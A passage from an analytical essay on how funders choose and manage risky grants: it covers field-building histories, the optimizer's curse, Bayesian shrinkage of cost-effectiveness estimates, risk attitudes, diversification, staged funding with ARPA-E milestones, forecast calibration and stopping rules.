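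### What early money did for new fields

Field-building has no benefit-cost ratios to check, but there are some histories of past efforts. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, examined how several young fields grew. It found that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled the young field of AI risk and had good histories available. Because people mostly write histories of fields that survived, these cases can't show how often the methods succeed.

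Bioethics was his most detailed case. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders spent roughly $10–20 million on centres such as the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. Heart transplants and other new technologies, along with scandals over experiments on patients, had raised questions that American doctors' organisations preferred to avoid. When courts and government commissions wanted experts, the new bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics.

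Muehlhauser thinks that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the early money, but that its funders "got lucky". In Europe, doctors had kept their authority over medical ethics and bioethicists remained secondary figures, so similar spending there would probably have bought much less. He also notes that people still dispute whether the change did good, which is a problem for any measure that counts a field's growth as a benefit.

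Muehlhauser also studied two fields that barely grew. Cryonics aims to preserve people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology aims to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to exclude them. But the ideas may have been unworkable, and he is unsure whether better tactics would have changed anything.

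The first public-interest law firms of the conservative legal movement in the United States achieved little, partly because they depended on local businesses that dropped their principles when money was at stake. After a critical report in 1980, several foundations moved their money to other organisations, which did much better. In law and economics, a related academic field, 16 of the 33 economists whom one fellowship put through law school became academics.

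For Wild Animal Initiative, these cases are mildly encouraging evidence that conferences, courses and a research community can help build a field. They offer less support for the idea that the field would then improve animals' lives, because bioethics succeeded by supplying experts to institutions that already wanted them.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder with no bias would still be disappointed by the projects it chose. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten projects are all truly worth 1,000x, and the funder's estimates are too high as often as too low, with a typical error of about threefold. If the funder picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about six times the true value. With a hundred projects, it will be about 18 times.

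The size of the error matters as much as the number of projects. If the typical error is a factor of 1.6, as it might be for a well-studied programme, the project that ranks best out of ten looks only twice as good as it is. Estimates for research proposals have larger errors, so when a funder ranks them in one list with studied programmes, the proposals will take most of the top places even if they are no better.

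Optimism is a separate problem from the optimizer's curse and needs a different correction. If the threefold gap between Coefficient Giving's estimates and GiveWell's came entirely from optimism, Coefficient Giving could divide its estimates by three. The correction for the optimizer's curse depends on how uncertain each estimate is.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky proposed such a correction on the GiveWell blog in 2011, arguing that a funder should not take an estimate of expected value literally, even an unbiased one. The funder already has some idea of how good projects usually are, which statisticians call a prior, and should combine the estimate with it. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

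The arithmetic is simplest in powers of ten, so that 2 means 100x and 3 means 1,000x. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate x has a typical error of e, the corrected value is

(m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

In this example, the prior has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale, so the typical project is worth 316x and about two-thirds of projects fall between 100x and 1,000x. A research proposal has an estimate of 4.5, or about 31,600x, with an error of 1.0, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A direct intervention has an estimate of 3.5, or about 3,160x, with an error of 0.2.

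- **Research.** The prior has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 and the estimate a weight of 1. The corrected value is (4 × 2.5 + 1 × 4.5) ÷ 5 = 2.9, or about 800x.
- **Direct intervention.** The prior again has a weight of 4, but the estimate has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25. The corrected value is (4 × 2.5 + 25 × 3.5) ÷ 29 = 3.36, or about 2,300x.

Before correction, the research looked ten times as good as the direct intervention, and it now looks about a third as good. These corrected values are medians, but a funder who maximises expected value needs means, which are higher because the distributions have long upper tails. The research has a remaining standard deviation of 0.45, which gives a mean of about 1,350x, while the direct intervention has one of 0.19, which gives a mean of about 2,520x. The direct intervention is still better, but by less than a factor of two.

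The ranking depends on the prior. The table shows the corrected means for several priors.

| Prior median | Prior standard deviation | Research | Direct intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 0.5 | 540x | 2,150x |
| 316x | 0.5 | 1,350x | 2,520x |
| 810x | 0.5 | 2,870x | 2,870x |
| 1,000x | 0.5 | 3,390x | 2,960x |
| 316x | 0.66 | 2,870x | 2,870x |
| 316x | 1.0 | 11,900x | 3,200x |

A funder would prefer the research if it thought the typical project was worth more than about 810x, or if it kept the median at 316x but thought projects varied more, with a standard deviation above 0.66. If the funder compares medians, these thresholds rise to about 1,580x and 0.96.

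Past portfolios give some guidance on the median. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a median of 316x implies an average of about 610x. If the people who benefit live on $800 a year, the portfolios of the Global Innovation Fund, the CGIAR and DIV averaged about 310x, 600x and 1,100x, based on returns of 5, 10 and 17 to 1. The prior in the example is therefore in the middle of these three results. A median of 810x implies an average of about 1,580x, or a return of 25 to 1 at the same income. That is above all three portfolios but below the 39 to 1 that the DIV Fund now reports.

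The record gives less information about the standard deviation, which matters at least as much. If the five valued innovations are a guide, projects differ enormously, which favours a wide prior. A wide prior also implies that many projects do almost nothing, so a funder who adopts such a prior should expect more failures.

When an estimate is weak, increasing it raises the corrected value only slowly. In the example, making the research estimate ten times larger raises the corrected value by a factor of only 1.6, and the research would need an estimate of about 720,000x to beat the direct intervention. Better evidence has a much larger effect. If a study left the research estimate at 31,600x but cut its error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4.7, the two options would be equal.

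Dividing the research estimate by three to allow for optimism lowers its corrected mean by only about 20%, because the funder had already discounted most of the claim. This insensitivity also makes the method unhelpful for choosing among research proposals whose estimates have similar errors, since it brings the estimates closer together without changing their order.

The correction can reverse real comparisons. Before correction, the estimates were 6,500x for the lead scanner and 3,600x for the Congo nets. With the original prior and errors of 0.6 (a factor of four) for the scanner and 0.2 for the nets, they fall to about 1,600x and 2,800x. The scanner would still pass the current bar of 1,000x, but the nets would be the better use of the money. These errors are guesses, and 0.6 may be generous for an estimate that falls to a tenth when every doubtful input is set to its pessimistic end.

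The bell-shaped prior is open to objection, and a heavy-tailed prior changes the correction. Suppose the chance of exceeding a value s falls in proportion to s^(−1.5) and the estimate has an error of half an order of magnitude. The corrected mean is then about a quarter of the estimate, however large the estimate is. This is the strongest mathematical argument for taking huge estimates seriously, but it requires a fairly accurate estimate. With an error of a full order of magnitude, the corrected mean is only about 1/200 of the estimate.

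### Hurford's doubts and Karnofsky's hits

In *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* (2013), Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, argued against giving to causes whose effects nobody had measured. He pointed out that intuitions about what works often prove wrong when tested, and that estimates of cost-effectiveness tend to drop on closer inspection. He made an exception for money that buys evidence. Like Karnofsky in 2011, he treated a high estimate backed by little evidence as a weak reason to give.

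Five years after his post on priors, Karnofsky argued that a funder seeking hits should not require strong evidence, a high probability of success or expert agreement, partly because well-evidenced ideas tend to have funders already. He was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail. He thought a rule that would have excluded the Green Revolution or the pill was a bad one for this kind of giving.

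Hurford's and Karnofsky's positions are mathematically compatible, because Karnofsky in 2016 was still maximising expected value, but they disagree about what a lack of evidence means. Hurford treats it as a reason to expect a project to be ordinary or worse, while Karnofsky thinks it may be a sign that others have overlooked the project. Each can be right about different projects, so the dispute depends on whether a funder can tell those projects apart.

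Wildeford raised this doubt in 2016, writing that hits-based giving with poor selection could amount to random giving, which would do about as much good as the average project and possibly less than the best known work on global poverty. In the worked example, a random project averages 610x and the direct intervention 2,520x, so a funder would have to choose projects about four times as good as average to match the direct intervention. Wildeford did not reject the approach, though, and thought Open Philanthropy's early grants for cage-free campaigns might qualify as a hit.

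Karnofsky's answer was that a funder should hire specialists, or form close relationships with them, and let the person who knows most about a cause make most of the decisions. Choosing specialists well does reduce the error in an estimate. But he accepted that staff would sometimes recommend grants that their friends strongly supported and outsiders ignored. Friends who share the same information and assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement reduces the error much less than the same number of independent opinions would. Karnofsky asked staff to disclose such ties and seek out the best counter-arguments.

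He also suggested judging a project partly by how much good it would do if it fully achieved its goals. This is a reasonable shortcut when projects are equally likely to succeed, but otherwise it favors those with the largest claims, a problem he warned about in 2011.

GiveWell's 2026 grant for the Congo nets had strong evidence behind it and was still far above the funding bar. This counts against the claim that well-evidenced work is already funded, although nets might have been an exception.

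The DIV results support part of each view. A few projects produced most of the measured benefit, as Karnofsky would expect. But DIV used evidence to find them. It used outside reviewers, gave larger sums to ideas that had already passed a test, and paid for trials. The innovations that spread were more likely to build on established evidence, involve academic researchers and cost little per person. That result comes from only 41 innovations, and it is weak evidence about work that can't be tested in a trial, such as policy advocacy or basic science, which Karnofsky mainly wanted to exempt.

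## Choosing under risk, funding in stages and deciding when to stop

A funder may refuse a risky grant because it thinks the estimate is too high, and shrinking the estimate deals with that. It may also refuse because it dislikes the risk, even if it trusts the estimate. Of the two $1 million grants with the same expected value, one is certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If those odds are exactly right, whether a funder should still prefer the certain grant depends on what it wants to be certain of.

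### Three attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral funder, such as Coefficient Giving, compares expected values and has no preference between the two grants.

A funder that is averse to bad outcomes cares how the world turns out and gives extra weight to the worst possibilities. Suppose it thinks each malaria death matters in proportion to how many others there are, and that 600,000 people will die of malaria this year. It will only slightly prefer the certain grant, because it values the gamble as highly as preventing 498 deaths for certain. Preventing even 5,000 deaths would reduce the total by less than 1%, so the world is in nearly the same state whether or not the gamble succeeds.

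A third attitude is what philosophers call difference-making risk aversion. A funder with this attitude compares the world with its grant to the world without it, and dislikes risk in the difference. Suppose it values a difference by its square root, so that preventing four times as many deaths counts as twice as good. The gamble's 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths then scores 0.1 × √5,000 ≈ 7.1, the same as preventing 50 deaths for certain. This funder would choose a grant certain to prevent 60 deaths over the gamble, which prevents 500 on average.

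### The case against difference-making risk aversion

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. One of their examples uses a coin toss. The table shows how much good the world contains after each choice, where x is a small positive amount.

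| Choice | Heads | Tails | Difference the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 after heads, 20 + x after tails |

Choice A leaves the world at 20 or 10, and choice B leaves it at 10 or 20 + x, where x is small and positive. The odds are even in both cases. Anyone who cares only about the state of the world should prefer B. An agent who maximizes the expected square root of the difference they make prefers A whenever x is below 20. Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 2.5, apparently by mistake. Pandemic preparedness resembles B because it achieves little in a year without a pandemic and a great deal in a year with one.

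In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If both choose the risky project, together they are certain to save four lives. If both are averse enough to making no difference, they choose the safe project, which saves the same four lives in total but also does the harm. Two funders could make the same mistake if each chose a safer project over backing one of two rival vaccine designs, when one of the designs is sure to work.

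Benevolent people can also reach a bad result, for example by misjudging what the others will do. Greaves and colleagues reply, in an argument they admit is not conclusive, that Rio and Renzo have no false beliefs, so only their preferences can be at fault. Rio and Renzo would avoid the mistake if they cared about risk in the difference they make together. But then it is hard to justify limiting the group to the two of them, and if the group includes everyone, the attitude is close to ordinary concern for the world.

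Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with this attitude want their own lives to have mattered. Defenders answer that people judge other donors in the same way. For example, someone might object to a philanthropist who moves millions from child malnutrition to insect farms on a 1% chance that insects are sentient, and that objection has nothing to do with the meaning of the critic's own life. It may partly be distrust of the 1%, however. Defenders also point out that donors know much more about the effects of their gifts than about the state of the world, and that in the coin example the agent's success depends on how things would have gone anyway. Most grants are not linked to the rest of the world in this way, so a cautious choice will seldom be as plainly mistaken as choosing A. But a funder that takes the certain 60 over an average of 500 still prevents 440 fewer deaths on average,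 in exchange for confidence that it did something.

*Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to aversion to risk in the difference one makes, but adds that this attitude gives special status to doing nothing. Almost any action could backfire, and people with this attitude give those harms more weight than the harms of inaction. A donor whose default is a recurring gift would be reluctant to change it for the same reason. One fix is to treat each option in turn as the default. But in a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, the revised view can favour the long shot, because choosing the certain life then counts as risking the loss of a million others.

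### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Risk neutrality also has the awkward consequence that it can favor a gift that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who could give $1,000 to a global health charity or to work on preventing human extinction, where her gift might have a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of making the difference. If the future is valuable enough, the second gift has the higher expected value.

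One response is to ignore chances below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how donors divide the projects. Suppose 1,000 donors each consider funding a separate project with a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster. If each ignores chances below 1%, nobody gives. A single donor funding all 1,000 projects would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Greaves and colleagues similarly point out that the tiny number in Evie's case is the chance that she makes the difference, while the chance of extinction may be much larger.

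A better reason for Evie to hesitate is that nobody can measure a chance of one in a trillion trillion. The true figure could easily be a million times smaller, so she can refuse out of distrust for the estimate without being averse to risk. Coefficient Giving's grant for atorvastatin had an estimated 30% to 40% chance of success, so this problem hardly affects it.

### What diversification does

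Funding many bets makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but it helps less when the bets share an assumption. The table shows the chance that at least one bet succeeds when each has a 10% chance. In the last two columns, all the bets fail if the shared assumption is false.

| Number of bets | Independent | Shared assumption, 50% likely | Shared assumption, 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
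| 10 | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| 22 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 44 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

Suppose several bets depend on the same assumption, which is 50% likely to be true, and each bet has a 20% chance of success if it is. No number of such bets can raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 50%. Forty-four gene-drive projects would all fail if no government ever allowed a release. Grants chosen by the same few staff are also correlated, because the staff's mistakes affect all of them.

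The expected number of successes is the same in every column, so diversification makes results steadier without doing more good on average. It can do less good if the funder has to include weaker projects to reach 44. A funder may still want steadier results because its donors or staff would give up after a long run of failures.

Small donors gain the least from spreading their gifts. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a bed-net charity, a deworming charity or both. He thinks the nets are slightly better and that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good overall. If their average benefits are 10 and 9 units per dollar, splitting the gift equally lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%, assuming the two are independent, but lowers the expected good by 5%. Thousands of other people already support both charities, so his split barely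 changes the overall risk. If Mustafa cares more about the total good done than about whether his own gift does any, he should give everything to the nets.

A large funder has a better reason to spread its money, because its own spending uses up the best opportunities in the top cause until another dollar would do as much good in the second-best cause. Spreading also makes sense when only the best project within each cause will be used. If project values follow an exponential distribution with average v, the best of n projects is worth v × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) on average, so the nth project adds v ÷ n. The funder then does best by giving each cause a number of grants in proportion to its v. With averages of 5, 3 and 2, it would split 100 grants into 50, 30 and 20. If the value of every project counted, instead of only the best in each cause, all 100 would go to the first cause.

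### Paying in stages

A large funder can also pay for a project in stages and stop if the early results are bad. Suppose the first stage costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success, the second costs 10 and has a 50% chance, and success in both is worth 150. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 150 = 15. If the funder commits to both stages at the start, it spends 11 and gets an expected benefit of about 1.4 per unit spent. If it pays for the second stage only after the first succeeds, it spends 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average and gets 5 per unit spent.

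The expected saving is the cost of the second stage multiplied by the chance of stopping, or 8 units here. If the first stage had a 95% chance of success, staging would raise the return only from 6.5 to 6.8. Staging is therefore most useful when a project is likely to fail a cheap early test, as many drug candidates are.

Three complications reduce the benefit of staging:

- **A misleading test.** Suppose one project in five is sound, and the first stage passes 75% of sound projects and 10% of unsound ones. The return falls to 3.4, and a quarter of the benefit disappears because the funder has stopped good projects.
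- **Delay.** Each year's pause between stages costs about 9% of everything that follows, with a 4% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance that AI overtakes the work. In the example, staging is still better unless the pause lasts more than ten years.
- **Someone else's money.** If another funder must pay for the second stage and there is only an even chance that one will, the return falls to 3.75.

Natron Energy ran into the last of these problems. It developed sodium-ion batteries with money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that has funded risky energy technology since 2009. According to Grist, a climate news site, Natron announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors and closed in 2025. Lowry (2026) reports in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* that the National Academies, which advise the US government on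 science, want Congress to raise, from about $40 million to $120 million a year, the agency's funding for earlier awardees that are ready to scale up.

### Milestones at ARPA-E

ARPA-E has one of the best-documented systems for managing risky research in stages. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes the system as it worked up to 2015. The average award was $2.3 million. Before work began, the research team and an ARPA-E program director agreed on technical milestones, some of them "go/no-go" points at which the project might end. Every quarter, the program director rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, or red if it had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover.

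ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. When a team missed a milestone, the program director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team met a milestone easily, the program director might make later ones harder.

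The agency had no fixed rule, such as ending any project after two red quarters in a row. The National Academies point out that such a rule could end a project because its lead scientist had fallen ill. The rule would also have ended many more projects, about 110 of the 440, given that about 39% had at least one red quarter and a red quarter was followed by another 66% of the time. But a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter, and some recovered and finished after several red quarters in a row.

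The risk of discretion is that a program director who can rewrite a milestone can also keep a failing project alive. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 calls the milestones strict and says they let the agency move money quickly to the most promising technologies. But the earlier figures show that the milestones prompted discussion and seldom ended a project.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, analysed the agency's internal data and found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than other projects of the same final size. They conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive. The difference in results fits that conclusion if staff cut the weakest projects, but the cuts themselves could also have reduced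 the results, and there is no comparison group to tell these explanations apart.

The ability to stop also changes which projects a funder should choose. If two proposals have the same average score, the one that reviewers disagree about is more likely to be either excellent or useless. A funder who can end useless projects cheaply should prefer the disputed proposal. ARPA-E's program directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and Goldstein and Kearney found in a later paper that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

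Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies. It suits field-building less well, because a conference or a doctoral programme has no technical target that a team can miss.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

Some funders write down what they expect from a grant and check later. Coefficient Giving began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. Its grant proposals can include a table of predictions, each with a probability and a due date. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. After the due date, a staff member marks the prediction true or false.

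Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the results after staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it does not. The average was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

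The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events forecast at, say, 60% happened about 60% of the time. The exception was the eight forecasts of 90% or more, only five of which came true. So few forecasts are weak evidence of overconfidence, but overconfidence could matter a great deal. A plan with three steps that each look 95% likely seems to have an 86% chance of success, but if the true figure for each step is five in eight, the plan's chance is 24%.

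The staff were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, perhaps because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto also notes that the same person usually writes and scores a forecast, and may choose easy events or score unclear outcomes in their own favor. A funder could fix this by having a colleague score the forecasts.

A harder problem for research is that only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. A funder can learn within two years whether a grantee has hired staff or published a paper, but atorvastatin took 18 years to reach wide use. Accuracy on short forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones. Staff could forecast each step leading to the final result, so that they can check some forecasts early.

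GiveWell has had similar results. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examined 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events happened slightly less often than GiveWell expected when it thought them likely, and slightly more often when it thought them unlikely. GiveWell and the organisations it funds were also often too optimistic about timelines.

A funder can use a forecast to spot a problem in time only if someone has also paid to collect the data by the date the forecast is due to be checked. In January 2022, for example, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its best estimate for chlorine dispensers in April 2023 would be at least 6 to 8 times the value of cash. When April 2023 came, GiveWell had too little new data to update the estimate. The grant was about $65 million, and GiveWell later described a "difficult decision" about the programme after reviewing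 it.

### A rule for stopping

A funder deciding whether to continue should compare the expected future benefit with the remaining cost, ignoring money already spent. In the staged example, a project that has passed the first stage has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 150 = 75 for a remaining cost of 10, which is 7.5 of benefit per unit spent.

On its own, this rule can keep a bad project going indefinitely. If the second stage overruns and needs another 5, the project appears to be worth 75 for another 5, and the same is true after each further overrun. The funder must therefore lower its estimate of the probability of success after each missed milestone. Deciding in advance how far to lower it is easier than deciding after several years of working with the grantee.

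Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and finishing it costs 10. A good project is worth 75 and a bad one nothing. Good projects meet each milestone 70% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. A met milestone cancels a missed one, so the chance that the project is good depends only on the number met minus the number missed.

| Misses minus hits | Chance the project is good | Benefit per unit of remaining cost | Good projects that ever fall this far behind |
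|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.8 | – |
| 1 | 30% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.2 | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.5 | 8% |

A funder with a bar of 2 should stop when misses outnumber hits by two, and a funder with a bar of 1 should wait until the gap is three. The last column assumes that the milestones never run out, so it slightly overstates how many good projects a rule would end. Stopping at the first miss would end many good projects, and this is a strong reason not to treat every milestone as go/no-go.

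The rule is unfair to slow projects if the milestones are mainly dates. Grantees and funders both tend to be optimistic about time, so a good project may miss several dates while its science goes well. The National Academies note that the full effect of technologies such as gallium nitride, the material that made efficient blue light possible, took several decades to become visible. A funder who demanded commercial results after five years would have given up. For slow work, a better milestone is answering a question, such as whether a vaccine produces antibodies in monkeys, by a generous deadline.

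Strict rules also affect which projects researchers propose. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso's argument that firm termination rules work well for gradual improvements, but exploring something new requires tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon. A scientist who expects to lose funding after one miss will promise only results that are nearly certain. In 2026 the National Academies recommended that ARPA-E publish lessons from projects that missed their milestones and create performance measures that reward risk-taking.

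A funder can also stop a whole programme. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund while still reviewing proposals it had invited, and that it expected to fund fewer of them than planned. Closing a programme mid-round wastes applicants' time and may make them less willing to apply again. A less drastic choice is to redirect the money. ARIA (2026), Britain's agency for high-risk research, planned a second call for proposals worth £13.45 million to "pivot funding" within its programme on forecasting climate tipping points.

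### A small grant to keep a field alive

Closing a whole field whose expected benefit has fallen below the funder's bar may still be a mistake, because rebuilding it later could be expensive. Suppose a small research group costs $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. There is a 20% chance that by then a new method will make a $10 million programme in the field worth as much as $40 million spent at the bar, a gain of $30 million. If the group has disbanded, rebuilding it will cost $20 million, which cuts the gain to $10 million.

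Keeping the group together is therefore worth 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, or about $3.3 million with a 4% discount rate, which is more than the $2.5 million it costs. If rebuilding would cost only $5 million, keeping the group would be worth at most $1 million, and the funder should let it close. In general, a funder should pay at most the chance of needing the field multiplied by the smaller of the cost of rebuilding it and the gain from having it.

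Rebuilding a field costs most when it depends on trained people who would find other careers or on long-running records that nobody could reconstruct. It costs little when the knowledge is in published papers and any competent laboratory could resume the work. Wild animal welfare science depends mainly on one organisation, so the cost of rebuilding is a central question for any donor deciding whether to leave.

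The argument for such grants is easy to abuse, because supporters of any struggling field can say that a breakthrough might come. A funder can also count the same benefit twice if the original estimate of the field's value already included the chance of a later breakthrough. It can limit both problems by naming the event it is waiting for, recording how likely that event is, and setting a date when the grant ends if the event has not happened.
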